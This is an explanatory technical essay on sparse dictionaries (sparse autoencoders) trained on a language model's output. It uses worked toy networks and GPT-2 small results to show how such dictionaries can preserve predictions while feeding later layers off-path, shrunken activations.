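# Sparse dictionaries trained on a network's output, and the altered activations they cause in later layers

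## Background: sparse dictionaries and the two ways to judge them

A sparse dictionary, or sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small neural network that researchers use to describe what happens inside a large one. It takes the list of numbers the large network holds at an intermediate point and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, chosen from thousands. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can name, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks compute their answers.

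One way to judge a dictionary is to compare its reconstructed activations with the originals. Another is to put the reconstructed activations back into the network and check whether its predictions are preserved. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained dictionaries directly for the second test. In the language model GPT-2 small, the predictions were largely preserved, but the later layers received inputs quite unlike their usual ones. This result raises the questions of how a network can make nearly the same predictions from internal states it doesn't normally produce, and what can be wrong with an explanation that passes every test on the output.

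### The residual stream and layer normalisation

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and then passes these vectors through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

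A running total connects these parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A last step, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The stream's values at one token position and one depth form an activation vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream, so replacing it at layer 6 replaces all the information available to the layers from there on.

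One more component matters here. Before a layer takes its input from the stream, the network normalises it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula for layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here μ is the mean of the entries of x and σ is their standard deviation (with a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero). γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Because of the division by σ, the length of the vector has almost no effect on the layer that receives it. For example, leaving γ and β aside, (2, 0, −2) and the half-length copy (1, 0, −1) both become roughly (1.22, 0, −1.22).

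But the stream itself still holds the shorter vector. If the next layer adds (0, 3, −3) in both cases, the totals are (2, 3, −5) and (1, 3, −4), which no longer point the same way. Braun and colleagues note that normalisation can let the network recover from shrunken activations and produce similar outputs, but that the shrinkage still upsets the balance between the old contents of the stream and whatever later layers add. Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model by fine-tuning, which raised the largest model's loss by only 0.03. Braun and colleagues, however, worked with the ordinary model, which still has it.

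### Rewriting an activation as a sparse sum

Most of the 768 numbers, and most individual neurons, don't correspond to anything in particular, so reading them one at a time isn't very useful. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of the text than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction across many neurons. This works fairly well as long as only a few of the properties are present at once.

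If that is right, a sparse sum over a large set of directions should recover the properties. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. One of the directions they found was for Arabic script, which made up 81% of the tokens on which that direction was active but only 0.13% of the training tokens. No single neuron picked out Arabic script nearly as well. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also applied the method to the residual stream, which Braun and colleagues study.

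Their dictionary has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\,a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = D^{\top} z + b_d$$

The vector a is the input activation, and â is its reconstruction. Each entry of z belongs to one latent, an element of the dictionary that the papers often call a "feature". The encoder's weight matrix W_e and bias vector b_e determine how strongly each latent responds to a. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each latent is either off or has a positive value. Each row of D is one latent's direction, scaled to length one, and the vector b_d is a fixed offset. For GPT-2 small, D starts with 46,080 rows, sixty for every dimension of the stream.

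The standard way to train it uses what Braun and colleagues call the local loss, because nothing outside the dictionary's own layer enters into it:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad \phi = \frac{\lambda}{\dim(a)}$$

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the original activation vector and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latent activations. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much error they will accept to make the latent activations sparser, and dim(a) is the length of the activation vector, 768 here. A dictionary trained this way is called a local dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still defines a sparse autoencoder by an objective that combines reconstruction and sparsity.

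The aim is to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, small. Because a count provides no useful gradient for training, the L1 penalty is used as a substitute. But it also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active, so reconstructions tend to have too small a norm. An alternative is to keep only the k most active latents and discard the rest, which, as *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) points out, fixes L0 directly.

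During training, some latents also stop responding to any input. Braun and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays at zero over 500,000 tokens. Bricken and colleagues reset such latents during training to get more use out of the dictionary. Braun and colleagues chose not to, because it was unclear how resetting affects the kind of latents found. Other things being equal, they prefer a dictionary with fewer live latents.

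### Judging by the output

To apply the second test, researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, replace the activations there with the dictionary's reconstructions, and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. They then compare the resulting predictions with those of the original network.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

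$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the original network gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the spliced network gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the original as p and natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.027. The value depends on the order of the two distributions, but in either order it is zero only when they are identical. Braun and colleagues write the spliced distribution first, while *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which extends their approach to score its own sparse features, puts the original first.

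The cross-entropy increase is a related measure that compares the network's predictions with the real text. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 on the evaluation text that Braun and colleagues used. If splicing raises this by 0.1, the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about a tenth. The two measures can disagree on a single token. If the second candidate in the example above was the token that came next, the spliced network gave it a higher probability than the original did (0.3 against 0.2), so cross-entropy went down. The KL divergence is still above zero because the predictions changed, which makes it the more suitable measure for explaining the network as it is, including its mistakes.

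Earlier work had used the cross-entropy increase to evaluate finished dictionaries. Braun and colleagues also used the effect on the network's output to train them. They replaced the squared error in the loss with the KL divergence, kept the L1 penalty and left the network's weights frozen. The resulting KL-only dictionary is not trained to resemble the activation it replaces.

### The complaint against squared error

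They argued that "current SAEs focus on the wrong goal". Squared error penalizes each departure from the original by its size, regardless of how the network uses it. Suppose the stream at some layer contains one component with a variance of 100 that no later layer uses, and another with a variance of 1 that determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". If the dictionary has room for only one, leaving out the first adds 100 to the average squared error, while leaving out the second adds 1. Local training will therefore keep the unused component, and the spliced network will lose the information it needs to choose between "is" and "are".

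A real dictionary has far more than one latent. Braun and colleagues concede that the problem would go away if activations were built from a small, finite set of true directions, since a local dictionary would then find them all. They worry that there is always more to reconstruct, and they cite feature splitting as evidence. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 to 16,384 latents, the number devoted to base64 (a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits) went from one to three to many more. In the limit, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every data point, and it would then reconstruct the activations very well without explaining them.

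Bricken and colleagues recognised that a dictionary trained only on activations could in theory pick up structure in the training text that has no bearing on what the network does. They removed latents to see how the predictions changed, and the latents they studied closely had sensible effects. Some of the splits also mattered. Of the three base64 latents, one responds mainly to digits and makes the network less likely to predict another digit next, which is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. So splitting doesn't prove that capacity has been wasted. It does seem to show, as the complaint says, that squared error can't separate distinctions the network uses from those it ignores.

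An obvious objection to training on the output instead is that the output test had been the independent check on dictionaries, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so one may as well optimise for that. Their reply is fair if the aim is to explain performance, but less convincing if the aim is to learn *how* the network achieves it, because a good score on the output is then only indirect evidence.

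Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) had already trained sparse codes on a network's predictions in *Codebook Features*. They replaced activations throughout a transformer with sums of a few vectors from a learned codebook. Each code is either present or absent, and the k codes selected are those whose directions are closest to the activation's. But they trained the network along with the codebooks, and the results depended on this joint training. In their 24-layer model, with codebooks on the attention heads, next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 46.16%. When they froze the network and trained only the codebooks on the same prediction loss, accuracy fell to 31.22%. Training the codebooks on a frozen network for reconstruction alone gave 28.35%.

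Retraining a network to explain it has a serious drawback, because the explanation then describes the retrained network instead of the original. Braun and colleagues avoid this by leaving the network unchanged. Their task is also much easier, since they use one dictionary at one layer and its latents can vary in strength. The poor results for codebooks in frozen networks are therefore weak evidence about how well a dictionary trained only on KL divergence should perform.

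### Off-path activations

Freezing the weights fixes how each later layer responds to a given input, but a dictionary can still change the inputs those layers receive. Braun and colleagues recognized from the start that a dictionary might produce the right predictions through a different computation, for instance by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the network normally leaves unused or uses for another purpose.

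Downstream activations are the activations of the layers after the splice. They are off-path activations when they differ markedly from those of the original network on the same input. The usual measure of this difference is the downstream reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations at a given later layer. Braun and colleagues later included this error in the loss of a second type of dictionary.

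That such differences are possible at all follows from the fact that many different streams can lead to one and the same output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, put this in terms of a behavioural null-space. Let ψ be the whole computation from some layer to the output, and X a set of activations at that layer. The null-space is the set of all changes v that make no difference to the result:

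$$\mathcal N(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\,\}$$

If a dictionary's error lies in this set, the KL divergence is zero, so training on it does not correct the error. Grant and colleagues call such a change in the activations harmless to claims about ψ as a whole. It may still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, where the activations can differ even when the final output does not change.

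"Not the network's own activations" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that an activation differs from the one the original network produces on the same input. The stronger claim is that the original network produces nothing like it on any input. Suppose a spliced network is given a sentence about Paris, and its layer 9 activation is exactly the one the original network has for a sentence about Rome. Only the weaker claim is true in this case. A large downstream reconstruction error supports only the weaker claim.

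Evidence for the stronger claim has to come from comparing whole collections of activations. Grant and colleagues did this with ready-made sparse autoencoders for layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. They took 2,000 reconstructions and measured the distance from each to its original. They also computed the earth mover's distance, roughly the least total movement that would turn one cloud of points into another, between the reconstructions and a sample of natural activations. This distance was larger than the one between two natural samples, which suggests that the reconstructions as a group lie partly outside the usual range. It can't show that any particular vector is one no text would produce. The earth mover's distance can also miss errors. If a dictionary shuffled the natural activations among the inputs, the two clouds would coincide, even though every prediction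 could rest on the wrong activation.

The stronger claim matters because unfamiliar activations can change how a network computes its output. Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit in which an intervention produces the expected classification, but in one case does so entirely through a unit that stays at zero on every natural input. They call this a hidden pathway. They also show that a change with no visible effect in one context can alter the output in another, so agreement on the test data doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they argue that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming about the network.

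## A small network worked by hand: the same output from different activations

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how a dictionary can preserve every prediction and still misdescribe the computation. A second example, with a residual stream, shows what happens when the reconstruction's norm is too small. Both networks are invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

### A unit the network leaves idle

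Suppose the layer with the dictionary holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the next layer computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$$

The network chooses between two tokens. The first token's score (or logit) relative to the second's is u + v, so that token's probability is 1/(1 + e^−(u+v)). On the training data, h = (2, 0), so u = 2, v = 0 and the probability is 0.881.

We now splice in a dictionary with a single latent. Its encoder responds to h₁, but its decoder direction is (0, 1). The latent's activation is 2, so the reconstruction is (0, 2), and the next layer has u = 0 and v = 2. The sum is still 2 and the probability still 0.881, so the KL divergence is exactly zero, but the squared error at the next layer is (2 − 0)² + (0 − 2)² = 8.

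We can tell the two networks apart by intervening on their activations, even though their predictions on the training data are the same. If we set v to zero in both, the original still outputs 0.881, while the spliced one drops to 0.5, which is chance. If we set u to zero instead, the results swap. Someone who studied only the spliced network would conclude that the prediction depends on v, which is false of the original network they set out to explain.

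This is a small example of Braun and colleagues' concern about later transformations that the network leaves unused or uses for something else. The problem can also appear without a researcher intervening. Suppose that in legal documents another component subtracts 1 from h₂ just before the next layer. The original network then has h₂ = −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so its prediction doesn't change. The spliced network has h₂ = 1, and its probability falls to 0.731. If the training data contain no legal documents, the KL loss doesn't include this error.

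This example doesn't show whether training would find an idle unit. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but interventions optimised for the output often used them.

### A shortened stream

Normalisation makes each layer of a transformer almost insensitive to the length of its input, which gives a dictionary another way to depart from the original. The second example uses the simpler variant from *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The root mean square is proportional to the vector's length, so the example divides by length instead.

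Suppose the stream at the splice is (10, 0) and the first block after it adds (0, 2). The total is (10, 2), at 11.3 degrees to the first axis. A dictionary that gets the direction right but scales the vector by 0.3 produces (3, 0). The first block divides its input by the input's length, so it works from (1, 0) in both cases and adds the same (0, 2). But the total is now (3, 2), at 33.7 degrees. After the second block divides this total by its length, the second coordinate is 0.55 instead of 0.20.

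If the output is to stay the same, something has to compensate. A network in training can do this by adjusting its weights. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), a model with only normalisation and attention easily became insensitive to the scale of its input, but the residual stream made this harder in a full transformer. The full transformer compensated by learning attention outputs with larger norms than the stream they were added to. A frozen network can't adjust its weights, so the dictionary has to compensate instead.

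One way is to output (3, −1.4) instead of (3, 0). If the block still adds (0, 2), the total is (3, 0.6), which points in the same direction as (10, 2), so every later block that divides by length receives the same input as before. But the reconstruction points 25 degrees away from the original. It also contains a component of −1.4 that only cancels part of what the next block adds, and a researcher would be wrong to interpret that component as something the network represents at this layer.

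### What the output loss leaves open

In the two-unit network, (0, 2) is only one of many reconstructions that preserve the output. Every point on the line from (2, 0) to (0, 2) gives u + v = 2 and a KL divergence of zero, while the squared error at the next layer ranges from 0 to 8. The point (2, −5) also preserves the output. Its squared error at the dictionary's own layer is 25, but u and v are exactly right because ReLU discards the −5. So a large error at the splice can change the later activations less than a smaller one does.

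The gradient doesn't help to choose among these points. While h₁ and h₂ are both positive, the output depends only on their sum s, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial h_2} = \frac{dL_{\mathrm{KL}}}{ds}$$

Gradient descent applied directly to the reconstruction, starting from (0.5, 1.0), adds the same amount to both coordinates at each step until they sum to 2, and stops at (0.75, 1.25). Starting from (1.5, 0.1), it stops at (1.7, 0.3). Neither run changes the difference between the coordinates, which is what distinguishes the network's own activation from other activations that sum to 2. Training a real dictionary adjusts its weights instead, but their gradient is computed from the reconstruction's gradient and can't contain information which that gradient lacks.

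In any network, as in this one, the output loss is constant along a path of activations that the later layers map to the same output, so its slope along that path is zero. Training can bring the reconstruction to the set of activations that give the right output, but the output loss is the same for all of them.

The set of activations that produce the same output is probably smaller in a language model than in this example. The two-unit network maps two numbers to one, so many activations must share an output. GPT-2 small's last step instead maps 768 numbers to scores for about 50,000 tokens. Matching all of the resulting probabilities exactly should determine the final residual stream almost completely, apart from its length. Activations at layer 6 can vary more without changing the output, because several nonlinear blocks lie between that layer and the end. A trained dictionary also never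 reaches a KL divergence of zero, so its reconstructions can differ from the original activations in directions that affect the output only weakly.

There is some evidence that trained components use this freedom. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) connected an earlier part of an image classifier to a later part with one small trainable layer, and used the accuracy of the result to measure how similar the two joined layers are. A layer should come out as most similar to itself. It always did when they fitted the connecting layer to match activations directly, but when they trained it on the classification task, it did so only 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% in another. Layers far apart looked interchangeable, which they attribute to activations that are outside the receiving layer's usual range but still produce the right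 class. They used no sparsity penalty, so the output loss alone was enough to cause this. But picking one of ten classes is a much looser target than reproducing a whole next-token distribution.

For one simple kind of network, the freedom can be worked out exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal* (Lukas Braun and Erin Grant, not the Dan Braun and Satchel Grant of the earlier papers), studied networks that multiply the input by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

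$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1$$

so the hidden activations can change while the output stays the same. The freedom is so great that they found an optimal solution whose hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. Their result doesn't transfer directly to spliced networks, since it lets the second matrix change along with the first. A dictionary has to work with later layers that stay as they are.

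More data on inputs and outputs wouldn't settle the matter either. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small recurrent network with a feed-forward chain that has the same input–output behaviour at a fixed delay. Setting the input and observing the output at that delay can't distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording a single interior unit, even with a 10% sensor error, gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. In the two-unit example, a single reading of u is enough to settle the matter.

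In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, even under tests that intervene on its internal states. Internal evidence narrows the choice of explanations but may not leave just one.

### What the sparsity penalty adds

The KL-only loss also includes an L1 penalty on the latents. Reconstructions that produce the same output have the same KL term, so among them the loss is lowest for the one whose latents have the smallest L1 norm, however little weight the penalty has.

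In the two-unit network this is easy to work out. Every latent's direction has length one, so if a single latent produces the whole reconstruction, its activation equals the length of that vector. (This leaves out the dictionary's fixed offset, which could reproduce a single training point without any latent but can't do so for varied data.)

| Reconstruction | u, v | Probability | Squared error at next layer | Probability with v set to zero | L1 cost |
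|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the original | 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.731 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 0.881 | 8 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| (2, −5) | 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 | 5.39 |

Of these, (1, 1) has the smallest penalty, 1.41, compared with 2 for the network's own activation. The penalty rules out some poor choices, such as (2, −5), and gives (0, 2) no advantage over the original. But it also favors a reconstruction in which half the output comes from a unit the network uses and half from one it doesn't. Even if training began at (2, 0), the penalty would move the reconstruction away from it.

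The winning vector is also shorter than the original. Local dictionaries shrink activations too, but squared error limits how far this goes. For a latent whose true activation is g, the local loss is (g − z)² + φz, which is smallest at z = g − φ/2. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derive the same pattern, in which each activation falls short by a constant amount. If the later layers divide by length, the KL term limits shrinkage much less. In the stream example, the sparsity penalty is 3.3 for the compensated reconstruction (3, −1.4) and 10 for the original, although both give the same output. We would therefore expect strong shrinkage from a KL-only dictionary in GPT-2 small, and Braun and colleagues found it.

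The penalty can also merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose the two-unit network has h = (2, 0) on French text and h = (0, 2) on German text, and both produce the same next-token prediction. A local dictionary needs two latents, but a KL-only dictionary can use one, reconstruct both activations as (1, 1), and still match the network's output exactly. By Braun and colleagues' standards this is the better dictionary, because it explains the same performance with fewer live latents. It is also a better account of what the output depends on, since the language makes no difference to the prediction. But it is wrong about how the network computes the prediction, because the network uses a separate unit for each language.

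A penalty of this kind doesn't necessarily mislead. When Braun, Grant and Saxe looked for the solutions with the smallest hidden activations and output weights, the elephant was no longer possible. The hidden layer was fixed up to rotations and reflections, and the similarities between its activations reflected the structure of the task. If a language model already encoded its text in the way that gave the smallest L1 penalty, the penalty would likewise favour the model's own activations. But GPT-2's training included no such penalty, so we have no particular reason to expect this.

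*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a case where using fewer latents misrepresents how a layer computes its output. Olah trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a layer's output from its input, on a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. One input, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the data. Handling this input as the layer does takes three latents, one per coordinate. The transcoder instead learned a single latent that detected the input and produced the whole output, although the layer does not treat that input specially. Olah argues that such latents need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and his experiments showed that the product of the input's frequency and the penalty's strength controls whether they form.

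A sparse dictionary can also leave out a whole step of a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built network that computes "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true". Its first layer checks the two pairs, and a neuron in its second layer combines the results. The network can't produce the answer without that neuron. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent at one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Under enough sparsity pressure, the transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a latent at the second layer. Eight latents at the first layer worked as a lookup table from inputs to answers.

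A transcoder replaces part of the computation, whereas splicing in a KL-only dictionary only changes what the frozen layers receive. But the transcoder had to match both layers' outputs, which is stricter than matching only the final output, and the sparsity penalty still gave the shortcut a lower loss.

In the comments on the post, one reader suggested that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A reply defending the post said that two procedures can give the same answers even on those inputs and still work differently, as repeated addition and the school method of multiplication do. The reader responded that unfaithfulness matters to them only if it leads to wrong predictions about such inputs. The spliced version of the two-unit network fails even this more lenient test, because it gives the wrong probability for legal documents.

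## Dictionaries trained only on the output of GPT-2 small

The small networks in the last section were designed to make failures easy, so we can't use them to estimate how often a trained dictionary goes wrong in a real language model. Braun and colleagues trained KL-only dictionaries on GPT-2 small and compared them with local dictionaries trained on the same text. For the same cross-entropy increase, the KL-only dictionaries needed fewer than half as many active latents. They also caused activations in every later layer to differ much more from the network's own than the local dictionaries did.

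### One training step

The KL-only loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{KL-only}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,y) + \phi\,\lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here y is the original network's next-token distribution and ŷ is the spliced network's. As in the local loss, z denotes the latent activations and φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty.

A training step at layer 6 begins with a full forward pass of the frozen network on a batch of text, which gives the output y at every position and the activations a at layer 6. The dictionary reconstructs each a as â. The remaining blocks then run again on these reconstructions and produce ŷ. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss through the frozen blocks to â and into the dictionary, and only the dictionary's weights change.

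Because of attention, the reconstruction of the tenth token can affect the predictions at the tenth position and every later one, so its gradient sums the contributions from all those positions. The local loss treats each activation vector separately, so researchers can shuffle vectors from many texts together. They can't do this with the KL-only loss, because the later blocks have to process each text whole and in order.

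### The dictionaries and the training data

GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, numbered from 0. Braun and colleagues placed dictionaries in the residual stream just before blocks 2, 6 and 10, so ten, six and two blocks run after the splice. Each dictionary began with 46,080 latents. They trained it for 25,000 steps of 16 samples each, using 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens (about 410 million tokens in total) from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They evaluated it on another 500 samples.

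The researchers repeated the training with a range of sparsity coefficients λ to compare local and KL-only dictionaries at either equal L0 or equal cross-entropy increase. They had chosen the architecture and most training settings to get the best results from local dictionaries, then used the same choices for the KL-only ones. If this biased the comparison, it probably favoured the local dictionaries.

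### Fewer latents for the same predictions

At layer 6, for any L0 between 50 and 300, the KL-only dictionaries raised cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the local ones did. Braun and colleagues set the upper limit at 300 because a useful dictionary should activate far fewer latents than the stream has dimensions (768), and the lower limit at 50 because the cross-entropy increase begins to climb steeply around there.

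They also picked out pairs of dictionaries with similar cross-entropy increases, one pair for each layer:

| Layer | Dictionary | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | KL-only | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | KL-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | KL-only | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |

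An increase of about 0.144 means the probability of the correct token typically falls by 13%. Neither layer-6 dictionary preserves the predictions perfectly, but the KL-only one does as well as the local one while using 40% as many active latents.

If we match the dictionaries by L0 instead, the KL-only ones increase cross-entropy less. With about 40 latents active at layer 6, the increase was 0.099 for the KL-only dictionary and 0.228 for the local one. With about 18 active at layer 2, the increases were 0.043 and 0.101. The gap was proportionally narrower at layer 10 (0.131 against 0.202), but the KL-only dictionary also had fewer latents active there (62.3 against 74.9).

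The evidence for a reduction in live latents is weaker. The KL-only dictionaries had fewer than the local ones when both predicted equally well, but at equal L0 they had more at layer 2 (20,000 against 18,000) and at layer 6 (25,000 against 21,000). Braun and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate leaves fewer latents alive with little harm to the predictions, and that dictionaries with larger gradients during training tended to end up with fewer. The KL-only dictionaries had larger gradients than the local ones, so part of the reduction may come from gradient size rather than from what the loss optimizes.

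Training on the output takes longer than training with the local loss. On one A100 graphics processor, the layer-2 dictionary took 12 hours 24 minutes with the KL-only loss and 3 hours 45 minutes with the local loss. At layer 6 the times were 11 hours 20 minutes and 4 hours 45 minutes, and at layer 10 they were 10 hours 12 minutes and 5 hours 19 minutes. The slowdown shrinks from 3.3 times at layer 2 to 1.9 times at layer 10, as we would expect, because the second run and the gradient pass through fewer blocks.

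To test whether local dictionaries could catch up given the same computing time, Braun and colleagues doubled the dictionaries' training data to 800,000 samples and, separately, enlarged the dictionary from 60 to 100 latents per stream dimension. Neither change noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and cross-entropy.

A smaller check used TinyStories-1M, an eight-layer model with a million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. With the dictionary placed halfway through the model, training with the KL-only loss again clearly reduced the number of both active and live latents. Several of the other analyses were not repeated on this model, so the check mainly supports the efficiency result.

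Braun and colleagues conclude that local dictionaries must be learning features that aren't the most important for the network's performance. This is probably part of the explanation, but a KL-only dictionary can use fewer latents either by leaving out information that the network ignores or by reaching the same output by a route that the network doesn't use. L0 and cross-entropy look the same in both cases, so we need to look at the later layers to tell them apart.

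### Larger errors in every later layer

Braun and colleagues took the layer-6 pair of dictionaries with matching cross-entropy and compared the residual stream at each later layer with the original network's. The KL-only dictionary had a much larger reconstruction error than the local one at every later layer. The pairs at layers 2 and 10 gave the same result.

These two dictionaries increase cross-entropy by almost the same amount, about 0.144, so a researcher could not tell from the increase alone which one gives the later layers something close to their normal input.

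The comparison isn't entirely even, because the KL-only dictionary had 27.5 active latents and the local one had 69.4, and fewer latents usually mean a worse reconstruction. But sparsity can't be the main cause of the KL-only dictionary's larger downstream error. Braun and colleagues also trained a dictionary to match both the output and the later layers, and it came close to the local dictionary's downstream error with only 36.8 active latents.

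In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the activation vector at the first position of each text has a length of about 3,000, far more than at other positions. The KL-only dictionary shortens it to 11% of its length, so the reconstruction is at least 2,670 away from the original. That is a squared error of at least about 7.1 million, or roughly 7,000 per token when averaged over 1,024 positions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that two activations at this layer are on average about 82 apart, which is about 6,700 when squared. If an average squared error includes the first position, that one token could therefore add about as much to it as replacing all the other activations with unrelated ones.

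For this reason, we shouldn't read too much into the size of the raw errors. Measurements that separate the first position from the rest, or that put all vectors on the same scale, are more informative.

### How much of the error is shrinkage?

Braun and colleagues provide both. Their norm ratios, for the same pairs of dictionaries, are:

| Layer | Local, first position | KL-only, first position | Local, other positions | KL-only, other positions |
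|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The shrinkage therefore also affects positions after the first. At layer 10, an ordinary reconstruction from the KL-only dictionary is less than a sixth as long as the original. Braun and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation.

To see how much error the shrinkage causes, let r be the norm ratio and θ the angle between the reconstruction and the original. The squared error, as a share of the original's squared length, is

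$$\frac{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = 1 - 2r\cos\theta + r^2$$

If the direction is exactly right, this equals (1 − r)². For the KL-only dictionaries, that is about 0.11 at layer 2, 0.48 at layer 6 and 0.72 at layer 10. For the local dictionaries, it is below 0.01 at all three layers. These figures are rough because the table gives averages and the ratio varies from token to token. Shrinkage alone would therefore cause a large error in the KL-only dictionaries at layers 6 and 10.

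The formula also shows why the squared error is a poor guide to direction when the reconstruction is short. With r = 0.31, the error is 0.48 if the reconstruction points in exactly the same direction as the original, and only 1.10 if it is at right angles to it. With r = 0.92, the errors are 0.006 and 1.85.

Braun and colleagues therefore applied layer normalisation, without its learned weights, before comparing the activations. They computed the explained variance, the share of the variation in the original activations that the spliced network's activations account for, at layer 6 and every later layer. Normalising greatly increased the explained variance for the KL-only dictionary, but it remained higher for the local dictionary.

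Some of that improvement may come from the first position, because it counts no more than any other after normalisation. The error that remains after normalisation is in direction, which is harder to dismiss than an error in length.

Shrinkage can still contribute to the remaining error, however. As in the hand-built stream, a reconstruction that has the right direction but too small a norm leads to a wrong direction one block later. At a norm ratio of 0.31, the next block's contribution is about three times as large as it should be relative to the reconstruction. Normalising at layer 9 can't correct the change in direction that results from shrinkage at layer 6.

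Measurements at the splice itself are better evidence that the dictionary gets the direction wrong to begin with. The cosine similarity between reconstruction and original there was significantly lower for the KL-only dictionaries than for the local ones, though Braun and colleagues point out that the local dictionaries had the advantage of more active latents. To find out how much of the downstream error is due to shrinkage, one could rescale each reconstruction to the length of the original activation before running the remaining blocks, and measure how much the error falls.

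The shrinkage also gets stronger with depth, from 0.67 at layer 2 to 0.15 at layer 10. This may be because only two blocks follow a dictionary at layer 10, so fewer additions can upset the balance of the stream, and the sparsity penalty can shorten the vectors further before the predictions get worse. But the dictionaries also have different sparsity coefficients, so this is only a guess.

### Do the latents have more influence on the output?

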